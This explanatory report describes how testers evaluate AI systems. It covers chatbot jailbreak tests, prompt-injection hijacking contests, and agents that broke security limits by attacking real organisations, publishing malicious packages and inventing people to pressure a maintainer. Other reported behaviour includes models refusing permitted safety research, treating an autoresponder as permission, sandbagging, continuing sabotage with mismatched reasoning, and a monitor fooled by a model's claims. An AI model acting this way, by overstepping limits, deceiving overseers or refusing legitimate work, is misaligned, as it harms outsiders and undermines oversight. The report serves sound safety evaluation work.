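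Anthropic gave the two institutes several versions of the filters that protect its Claude models against biological misuse. The testers found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards because blocking that attack alone would not have stopped similar ones.

Both companies wrote these accounts and chose what to include, and neither reported how many attacks failed or which weaknesses remained. The accounts are still good evidence that government testers can find serious problems a well-funded developer has missed, because neither company had much to gain from inventing flaws in its own products.

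### The covert tests of 2026

In the covert tests described earlier, investigators from GAO, Congress's audit office, got a usable attack plan from each of four chatbots in under 12 hours. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reported that the companies didn't know about the tests at the time. The strength of these tests, which took place after release, is that the investigators faced the same safeguards as any customer, including account suspensions. By contrast, OpenAI had switched off its account bans when UK AISI tested its systems.

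GAO assigned the chatbots at random to its two scenarios, a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. In the report it published on 18 November, GAO withheld the investigators' prompts and didn't say which chatbot produced which plan.

To check the plans, GAO investigators consulted experts, did their own research and visited sites. They judged the plans "largely viable" but found mistakes. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), an Associated Press story, mentions roads in the wrong place on a map and high walls that would have hidden the targets. International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one plan named a date when the event it depended on wasn't taking place. For safety, the investigators changed some of the checks and left some instructions untested.

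One company suspended a GAO investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether a safeguard or a malfunction was responsible. Suspending an account after the user has received a harmful plan may help the police, but it's too late to stop the model from providing the plan.

### The companies' objections

Anthropic's main complaint was that GAO hadn't compared the chatbots with ordinary internet searches. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much the chatbots added. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any gain in speed was outside the investigation's scope.

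That reply weakens one of GAO's own claims. GAO acknowledges on its summary page that the information "wasn't new" but says the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours, rather than the weeks or months it would otherwise take. GAO didn't time anyone working without a chatbot, so the claim rests on judgement. Testing it would require an uplift trial like the ones in biology.

OpenAI raised a related objection that the report didn't consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators already knew or had found elsewhere. GAO pointed to the description of its methods and maintained that ChatGPT had eventually provided information that someone could use in an attack.

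The companies also objected that the models were old. Homeland Security Newswire lists them as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the spring, and an OpenAI spokesperson made the same point to ABC News, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, added that it treats paid American accounts like GAO's as less risky than free or foreign ones. That may be sensible on average, but an attacker can easily get a paid account.

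OpenAI offered some evidence of improvement. It sent the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses to GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer alternatives. Nobody outside the company has verified this result, and it shows only that the old requests work less well on the new model. GAO's investigators kept trying when ChatGPT refused, and a real attacker using Astra would presumably do the same.

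GAO conceded Anthropic's point about too few trials. Each chatbot went through only one test, and by the Wilson formula used earlier for cyber ranges, one success in one trial is consistent with a long-run success rate anywhere from 21% to 100%.

Anthropic also told GAO that it couldn't verify the findings, but it didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system. This was the main thing GAO set out to show, and the objections don't refute it. OpenAI found three responses that fell short of its own policies. If those three were among the 325, the failure rate was below 1%, and GAO still got information it considered usable. Kevin Walsh of GAO said one company had sorted the responses to more than 300 of the investigators' prompts into roughly equal groups of harmless answers, refusals and redirections to something safer. Walsh remarked that this was "almost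 showing off their safeguards". But an attacker can ignore hundreds of refusals after getting the few answers they need.

### How a hijacking test works

To test for hijacking, testers give an agent an ordinary task in a simulated setting, such as finding a date for a meeting in a made-up mailbox. They plant instructions from an imaginary attacker where the agent will read them. A program then checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. It should also check whether the agent completed its original task, since an agent that refused to open any email could not be hijacked this way but would be useless as an assistant.

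The American institute's study of January 2025, which NIST published, is now mostly of historical interest because the model it tested is so old, but it shows how much a score depends on the attacks used. The institute used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks and attacks, to test an agent running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The testers then worked with UK AISI's red team to design new attacks for that model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time.

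The institute also added attacks with worse consequences, in which the attacker tried to make the agent run a malicious program, steal a large collection of files, or send personalised scam emails. These attacks frequently succeeded. An overall success rate counts every hijacking equally, but an agent that hands over its user's passwords 2% of the time is more worrying than one that sends a pointless email 20% of the time. NIST therefore recommended looking at the results for each kind of harm as well as the average.

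### DeepSeek and the American models

CAISI used both kinds of test in September 2025, when it compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. It found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as the American agents to follow malicious instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent scam emails, downloaded and ran malicious software, and gave away users' login details.

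For the safeguard test, CAISI made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of them, and the American models with 8%.

The gap is too large to be due to chance or to small differences in how CAISI ran the tests. At the time, a company choosing a model for an agent that reads outside email had a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's. But "12 times as likely" doesn't measure how safe the American agents were, because the ratio would be the same if attacks succeeded 1% of the time on American agents and 12% on DeepSeek's, or 8% and 96%.

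The 8% figure comes from testing the American models against a common jailbreak, which their developers had probably seen and trained against. UK AISI's experts, who were free to invent new attacks, got past the safeguards of every system they tried. So the comparison is good evidence that American developers had done more to block known attacks, but weak evidence that their models could withstand a determined attacker.

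DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can remove their refusals, which makes those refusals less important than they would be on a closed system. Resistance to hijacking still matters, because a company that runs an open-weight agent on its own computers has good reason to keep the agent's defences in place.

### Public contests

A government red team may have only a few dozen people, so some testers invite the public to attack agents for prize money. In spring 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a contest with UK AISI's support. Participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models across 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 of those attempts, about 3%, made an agent break its rules.

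The AI Security Institute used attacks from the contest to check whether more capable models are harder to attack. It compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found that differences in score accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

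Gray Swan published results from a larger hijacking test in 2026. This time the attacker's instructions had to reach the agent through material such as emails, documents or code, and the agent had to carry them out without giving the user any sign that something was wrong. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

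The rates probably make the agents look safer than they were, because participants were experimenting and each failed experiment counted as an attempt. Someone who used only the best attack from the contest would expect to succeed in much more than 0.5% or 8.5% of attempts.

### Repeated attempts

Even a low success rate gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

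1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The term (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that every attempt fails. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time, the chance of 25 failures in a row is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%, so the attacker has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Success rate of one attempt | 10 attempts | 25 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 12% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 22% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 72% | 99% |
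| 8.5% | 59% | 89% | Over 99% |

A hijacker may be able to make 100 attempts just by sending 100 emails, and the victim may never notice the ones that fail. Someone attacking a chatbot's safeguards has to be a little more careful, because the developer may close the account after a run of suspicious requests. This is a good reason to ban accounts quickly, even though bans don't change how the model answers any single request.

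Real attempts are rarely independent, however. Some attacks work nearly every time on a given agent, while others fail no matter how often they are repeated. Suppose half of a set of attacks succeed 10% of the time and the other half never succeed. The average success rate is 5%, as before. After 25 attempts with each attack, about 93% of the first half would have succeeded at least once, but none of the second half, so the overall figure would be 46% instead of 72%.

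The American institute saw this in its study of January 2025. On average, its attacks succeeded 57% of the time with a single attempt and 80% with 25 attempts. If every attack had been equally likely to succeed, as the formula assumes, 25 attempts would have raised the figure to almost 100%. Testers who want a realistic figure therefore need to run the repeated attempts, as the institute did, and not just calculate the result.

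### Fixed sets of attacks

Testers like fixed sets of attacks because they are cheap to run, give every model the same test, and can show whether an update has reopened an old weakness. But the results usually make models look safer than they are. Once a set is public, developers can train their models to resist the attacks in it, which improves the scores even if the models are no better at resisting new ones. A real attacker can study the model and try something else, as the testers did when they raised the attack success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81%.

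OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra has this weakness because the 325 requests came from conversations with an older model. To find out whether Astra is harder to misuse, GAO would have to give investigators another 12 hours with it and let them change their approach as they went.

Results from skilled human attackers are more realistic but harder to compare. If one team needs five hours to break a model and another team needs ten hours to break its successor, the safeguards may have improved, or the second team may have been less skilled. Testers can reduce this problem by having the same people attack both models, but those people will have learned from attacking the first.

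### When a result expires

The result of a capability test stays relevant for as long as people use the trained model that was tested. Safeguard results can go out of date sooner because they depend on the whole product, including filters, monitoring and rules for banning accounts, and the developer can change any of these overnight without giving the model a new name.

A test result can become too pessimistic if the developer later strengthens the safeguards, as OpenAI did after UK AISI found weaknesses in its prototype safeguards in 2025. The result can become too optimistic if, for example, the developer loosens a filter because it blocks too many biology students, or connects the model to a new source of outside documents that no one has tested for hidden instructions. A report on safeguards therefore needs to specify the date and the exact configuration tested, and a developer that changes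 the configuration needs a new test.

A result can also go out of date even when the product stays the same. Davies says attackers and defenders adapt to each other, with attacks becoming more sophisticated as defences improve. A safeguard that took seven hours to break last year might take ten minutes today if someone has since published a method that works on it.

If a model is closed, its developer can block a new method of attack for everyone at once, but no one can do this for open-weight copies that people have already downloaded. UK AISI still sees value in strong safeguards on the most capable closed models, even if open ones later catch up. The delay creates what it calls an "adaptation buffer", which gives governments and companies time to prepare for when the same ability is cheap and widely available.

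## How do testers find out whether an agent breaks security limits on its own?

An agent can cause harm even when nobody attacks it and its user has good intentions. While working on a legitimate task, it may meet an obstacle and get past it by doing something nobody authorised. OpenAI treated this as a separate danger from malicious use when it decided what protections GPT-6 Astra needed.

Testers need a propensity test to find out whether an agent breaks security limits on its own, because they have to see what it does when it could also stop or ask. UK AISI introduced a capability test for part of the problem in March 2026. This benchmark measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox, the sealed-off computer environment in which testers run them. It doesn't show whether an agent would try to break out, and an agent that fails the test may still do harm with the access it already has.

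### What a test needs

Suppose you ask an agent to book you a flight to Edinburgh on Friday for under £150, using your own card. The airline rejects the card. The agent finds a colleague's card details in a shared folder, pays with those and sends you the ticket. A test that checks only the final result would pass this agent, because the flight, date and price are right. The same test would fail an agent that stopped and told you the card was rejected, even though most people would prefer the agent to do that.

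Anthropic found a similar case in the training of its Claude Mythos 5 model. The model needed to buy a ticket on a simulated website and had no card, but it had access to a colleague's. It noted that using the card might be financial misuse, then decided to go ahead because it was in a sandbox.

To catch an agent breaking security limits on its own, testers have to decide beforehand what it may do and tell it. An instruction like "Pay only with my card" sets a clear limit. If the agent is told only "Book me a flight", people can disagree about whether it did anything wrong.

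The agent also needs a realistic opportunity to exceed the limit. The colleague's card has to be within reach, and the permitted route has to be difficult or blocked so that the agent has a reason to look for another. The opportunity may come very late. In one of the incidents described below, Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against the target it was allowed to attack before it turned to a real company, so a test that ended after a few hundred actions would have missed the problem.

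Testers then need a full record of every step, including the agent's written reasoning, and a rule for telling a misunderstanding from a knowing violation. The rule might depend on whether the agent had been told about the limit, showed any sign of noticing it, and carried on. The written reasoning helps testers judge this, but models don't write down everything that affects their choices. Testers can learn more by running the same situation again with one change, such as a more explicit limit.

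### UK AISI's runs in July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* describes the best-documented government case, which arose while the institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. The institute ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in total. It gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems. They stopped the runs within an hour and then reviewed all 122. In 10 of them, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run.

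In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent malicious files to real people, and one left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute had seen no clearer example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically told to. The institute found no real-world harm from these incidents, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

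Most of the nineteen actions came from one line of activity by one agent, so counting runs is fairer than counting actions. Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%), while the other five models never did so in 44 runs. The Wilson formula would give an interval of 11% to 35% for Mythos 5, but it assumes the runs were independent, and some agents built on what others had left behind. The runs show that current agents can act outside their limits, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often this happens.

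The test was not designed to distinguish misunderstanding from knowing violation, and it did so poorly. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the simulated networks that the agents could attack and listed several systems as off limits. AISI acknowledges that it never prohibited the agents from using the internet for anything else or from manipulating people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. But some agents went outside the task even though they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

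A second testing organisation disclosed similar cases on the same day as UK AISI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

### GPT-6 Astra in September

UK AISI then used lessons from past incidents to build a deliberate test, which it ran on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model. This time the internet was simulated too, so the agents could not reach anyone real. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the testers gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task. This creates the strongest incentive for the agent to go outside the limits.

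The institute counted how often each model carried out a complete supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people trust and install. Nobody had asked the models to do this, and the targets were outside the task's scope. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

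These figures count the attack only when it succeeds, so they reflect both willingness and skill. Astra is a much better hacker than Sol, which could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the institute found that Astra also engaged in unsanctioned attack activities in general at a higher rate.

To check whether unclear instructions were the cause, the testers rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It sometimes argued that the attack was harmless or that nothing prohibited it.

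Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This behaviour is hard to score. Asking is better than not asking, and "use your best judgement" does leave the decision to the agent. But a careful employee wouldn't take that answer from an office autoresponder as permission to attack another company. It would be useful to know how Astra responds to a plain "no".

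The testers got the 29.2% figure with Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking in the public version, switched off, and in a situation they chose because it was likely to provoke the behaviour. The figure therefore doesn't tell us how often the released product would attack. It does show that the trained model has this tendency and that the released product depends on the filters to hold it back. Some people, such as the developer's own staff and approved security testers, get versions with fewer safeguards, which are closer to the test conditions than the public version is. A hacking filter also wouldn't prevent a case like the colleague's credit card, because no hacking is involved.

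The institute thought it "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation, which is about as far as the evidence goes.

### OpenAI's opposite result

OpenAI tested the same two models and found the reverse. Its launch announcement describes a test, based on OpenAI's own Hugging Face incident, of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when given a difficult or impossible task. Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI's system card adds that in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

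The security company Socket objected to how OpenAI presented this. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the company points out that the launch announcement leaves out the independent findings about simulated attacks and fake identities, which the system card also describes.

Both sets of results could be right. Sol did far better on UK AISI's test than on OpenAI's, so the results can't be explained simply by UK AISI's test being harsher. The two tests put the models in different situations and counted different things, so neither gives a general rate of rule-breaking. OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face incident when it trained Astra, and improvements made after one incident may not carry over to a different kind of opportunity to break rules. A buyer who saw only the 0% result would have been badly misled about what the model might do.

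### Hugging Face and the four Anthropic incidents

The other evidence from 2026 comes from developers' own tests that went wrong. Agents from an OpenAI hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. An independent investigation that METR published the same month found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Testing one agent at a time could easily miss behaviour like that.

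In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files, as Help Net Security reported.

Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests for cases involving its own models, and on 30 July disclosed that they had breached three organisations. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, that this search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million records of many kinds and found no other incident as severe.

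In all four cases the instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a mistake by those running the test had left it connected. Anthropic describes what followed:

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's live database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for its fictional target because the names were nearly identical, downloaded user records and deleted an account |
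| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated outside system after its assigned target shut down, and stopped when it recognised a real company |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Tried to abandon a task it had accidentally made impossible, couldn't because of a set-up error, and broke into an outside system |

Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages deliberately to check them.

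The advantage of incidents like these over staged tests is that the targets were real. But four incidents among 481 million records don't give a meaningful rate, because most of those records probably came from work that gave the model no opportunity for such an incident. The incidents are also weak evidence about everyday use, where nobody is instructing the model to carry out a cyber attack. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on its released Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

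### Why the agents did it

People disagree about whether such cases show a drive to finish the task, bad instructions or something more worrying. In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had believed that the real targets they attacked were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now blames recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

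Anthropic reached this view by replaying moments from the incidents with one thing changed. For Opus 4.7, it measured how often the model acted against the real company:

| What Anthropic added to the replay | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was a real, long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that the model did not have permission | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
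| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, so further proof made no difference. It had assumed it had permission, and it mostly stopped when it learned that it didn't. The model seems to have carelessly misunderstood what it was allowed to do, since it questioned its authority in only 1.5% of replays.

Mythos 5's behavior is harder to excuse. When it was about to commit to its plan, signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged this from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live stopped it from following its original plan, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

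Mythos 5 could also interpret the evidence correctly when it had no stake in the answer. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled about 1% as real.

Bad instructions explain some of this. None of the four prompts stated which systems were in scope. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of its limits immediately before a harmful action, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40%, and without one it never stopped. So a clear instruction at the start of a 30-hour task may have little effect by the end. Astra's attacks after UK AISI had rewritten its instructions also support this.

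The best-supported explanation is that agents break limits to finish their task. UK AISI concluded that its agent had acted fundamentally to solve the problem it had been set. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents. It also replayed the internal research model's run with an option to give up without penalty. The model took that option every time when it had just lost its target, but only 40% of the time later, when it was already well into working out whether the internet was real.

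The evidence that agents hide what they think or do is weaker. Mythos 5 was twice as likely to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that its operators wouldn't read the answer (27% against 13%). Tools for examining its internal workings gave weak hints that it was less sure than it claimed that it was in a simulation. Anthropic found no attempts at concealment in its own incidents, but in UK AISI's July runs, an agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless after someone challenged it.

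An agent can break security limits just to finish its task if it gives little weight to who gets hurt. It doesn't need secret plans, and because every agent has a task, the absence of such plans isn't very reassuring.

Anthropic suspects that models learn to cross boundaries partly from flawed training exercises that reward cheating. In its tests, none of its production models attacked a simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained on such exercises did so in 38% of runs. Anthropic also says it was a mistake to leave out of Mythos 5's training some exercises that teach a model to accept failure. It had left them out partly because employees found the version without them more usable.

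Anthropic did nearly all of this analysis of its own models, and other AI models did much of the grading. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

### Newer models

Anthropic then built simulated versions of these situations and tested eight of its models in them. One was a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. The other was a set of ordinary software tasks that a model couldn't complete without probing its sandbox or breaking out of it.

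| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to get out of the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst model on both tests, but its own figures show that Sonnet 4.6 did worse on sandbox escapes. The two tests rank the models quite differently. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, yet it took a severely harmful action in a third of the hacking runs. A government that ran only one of these tests could misjudge which model to worry about.

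The hacking figures are also probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because the AI system running the exercise adapted its approach to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use.

### Making the tests safe

UK AISI had turned off filters and allowed internet access to test the models' full ability, but this put at risk people who hadn't agreed to be part of a test. The institute acknowledges that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

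A simulated internet, like the one in the Astra test, protects outsiders, but the model may notice the simulation and behave differently. The institute called this the main limitation of its Astra results. In Anthropic's simulations, models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that at least part of the situation was fake. Such runs can't show what the models would have done to a real target.

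Mixed signals about whether a model is in a simulation may be the most dangerous. Models do much of their training in simulations, so Anthropic thinks they may tend to assume they are in one when unsure. Anthropic's instructions also wrongly told them they had no internet access.

UK AISI announced three changes after the July alert. Testers must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, and the institute is building finer controls on what agents can reach. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a run, because the July alert came from general security monitoring after the fact. Finally, it is checking that every task has a permitted solution and limiting in advance how much harm an agent could do if it ignored its instructions.

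Anthropic introduced monitors that halt a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It also set requirements for outside partners to meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. Its pre-release tests now include impossible tasks, and it is adapting those tests to cover runs of thousands of turns and groups of agents.

Monitors can also miss violations. Anthropic tested one that reviews records after a run and found that it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it treated the model's statements that it was in a simulation as evidence that nothing was wrong. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. Reading an agent's reasoning helps testers understand why it broke a limit, but can also make them less likely to notice the violation.

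Some of this behaviour may never show up in tests short enough to fit between the end of training and release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour of that earlier model emerged only after a 24-hour review, when Anthropic's staff were using it under monitoring. The think tank concludes that testing before release is still necessary, but that control should rest mainly on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and handling incidents well.

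Testers also seem likely to keep making mistakes when they set up tests. The later mistake in UK AISI's Zero Energy range put nobody outside it at risk, because the range had no internet connection.

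## How do testers look for deception?

An agent that exceeds its permissions is harder to stop if it also gives a false account of what it did. Testers can compare the agent's actions with a list of its permissions. To establish deception, they also have to show what information the model had when it made the false statement, which is much harder.

### What counts as deception

For testing purposes, a model's behaviour counts as deception if it meets three conditions:

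- the model creates a false belief in someone, or tries to
- its records or behaviour show that it had the correct information
- the falsehood serves a goal, such as completing a task or avoiding correction

This definition doesn't require the model to be conscious or to have intentions in the human sense.

Suppose you ask an agent to check 50 invoices. It checks 30 and tells you that it has checked them all. Whether this is deception depends on the circumstances:

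| Circumstances | Classification |
|---|---|
| A software fault skipped 20 invoices, and nothing in the agent's records showed it | Error |
| You had asked for a sample report by a dishonest bookkeeper | Role-play on instruction |
| The agent's records show that it stopped at 30, and it reported 50 so that the task would count as finished | Deception |

Sandbagging is deceiving the tester by deliberately underperforming. In a test of how many invoices the agent could check, a sandbagging agent would stop at 30 even though it could have checked all 50.

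### Giving the model a reason to lie

One method testers use is to put a model in a situation where honesty would have a downside for it. In the 2023 insider-trading demonstration, an honest answer to the manager would have exposed the illegal trade. The messages in the simulation showed that the model had received the tip, so its denials couldn't have been innocent mistakes.

Apollo Research and OpenAI used this method on a much larger scale in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. In one scenario, a model found a document saying the model would not be deployed if it did too well on a chemistry test, and OpenAI's o3 sometimes got questions wrong on purpose.

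The researchers then taught the models a set of written rules against covert action and trained them to reason about the rules before acting. They compared the models before and after this training on 26 tests covering more than 180 simulated settings that differed from the training examples. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini.

That is roughly a thirtyfold reduction for both models. However, a model that had learned to hide its covert actions better could produce the same result, and OpenAI acknowledged that training against scheming carries this risk. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the models behaved better partly because they recognised the tests.

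### UK AISI's sabotage tests

AI companies use their own models to help with safety research. If a model secretly did this work badly, the company's next model could be less safe without anyone noticing. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested for this behavior in Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.

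Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company, while a second AI model played the user and made up the results of the assistant's commands. The assistant's job was to help change or monitor the behaviour of an AI system, for example by writing training data. In some scenarios that system was the assistant itself, which might give it a motive to do the job badly. The testers also varied the purpose of the research, the type of work, and whether the assistant worked alone.

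The testers found no sabotage. An AI judge flagged a few runs, but people reviewed a sample of these and found that the models had mostly given reasonable justifications for imperfect work.

This is somewhat reassuring about the models tested. But the testers never found a real case of sabotage, so they had no good way to check that the judge would recognise one. They also acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was very confident that nobody would catch it.

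Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to do the work. They objected, for instance, to research meant to reduce a model's self-preservation. Sonnet 4.5 even refused to help the institute's staff format descriptions of the test scenarios. An open refusal isn't deception, because the user knows the work hasn't been done.

When working alone, these two models often used the command that signals a finished task without attempting the task. The testers treated this as a refusal, which is fair if the model explained itself, since it had no other way to end the session. Without an explanation, using the command would be a false report that the task was finished.

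In 2026 the institute expanded the tests to 297 scenarios and ran them on Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the first two before release. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that the institute again found no sabotage that a model had started on its own, and that the two newest models hardly ever refused. In the paper of the same name, Kirk, Souly and colleagues add that all four models sometimes completed only part of a task. The cause could be limited ability, carelessness or very discreet sabotage, and testers can't always tell which from the work alone.

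### Taking over sabotage that has already begun

The institute also tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. It used another model to generate realistic records of an assistant undermining a research project. It cut these records off at various points and gave them to the model being tested as its own earlier work. The model could then report and correct the problem or carry on. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Opus 4.7 in none.

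Mythos Preview was also much more likely to hide what it was doing. The institute looked at cases where the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage and the model carried on. In 65% of them, Mythos Preview's written reasoning didn't match what it told the user, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A model that reasons about sabotage and then presents its work as harmless comes close to meeting the full definition of deception, because its reasoning shows it had the correct information. The institute doesn't know why Mythos Preview did this more often.

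These results don't show that Mythos Preview would start sabotaging research. Language models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given, which may explain some of the behaviour. UK AISI argues that the test matters in practice because companies may use several models on the same project, so one model could inherit another's bad work and should correct it.

### Comparing what a model says with what it did

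If an agent's report contradicts its activity log, testers have good evidence that the report is false. It is harder to show that the model had the correct information. UK AISI tried to do this for its most serious incident of July 2026, in which Mythos 5 attacked a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer.

The agent was clearly being deceptive when it invented people, since it created the accounts itself and used them to get its malicious code approved. It is less clear whether the agent was also being deceptive when it described the maintainer, a real person, as part of the simulation.

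Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recreated the moment just before the attack. During a long task, software periodically condenses an agent's earlier work into a summary, which the agent then works from. The investigators added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the agent continue, simulating the results of all its actions, or asked it directly about the target.

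With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the task. With all 16, it still went ahead with the attack in all 25 runs. When the investigators also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently continued an attack that they said, when asked, would harm real people. But when the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

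This does not prove deception, because a correct answer to a direct question shows only that a model can work out the truth from the information it has, not that it did so during the attack. When they attacked, all of these models often wrote no reasoning about real-world harm.

Järviniemi and colleagues blame "motivated reasoning", similar to the "biased reasoning" Anthropic found in its own incidents. When the investigators asked models whether the maintainer was real, they checked the responses for 15 types of clearly invalid argument. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Another was that the dates were in 2026, which was the current year.

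All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so the cause wasn't simply a lack of ability. But because the maintainer was real, any argument for the wrong answer had to point towards simulation. The evidence would be stronger if the investigators had also tried a case with a fictional maintainer.

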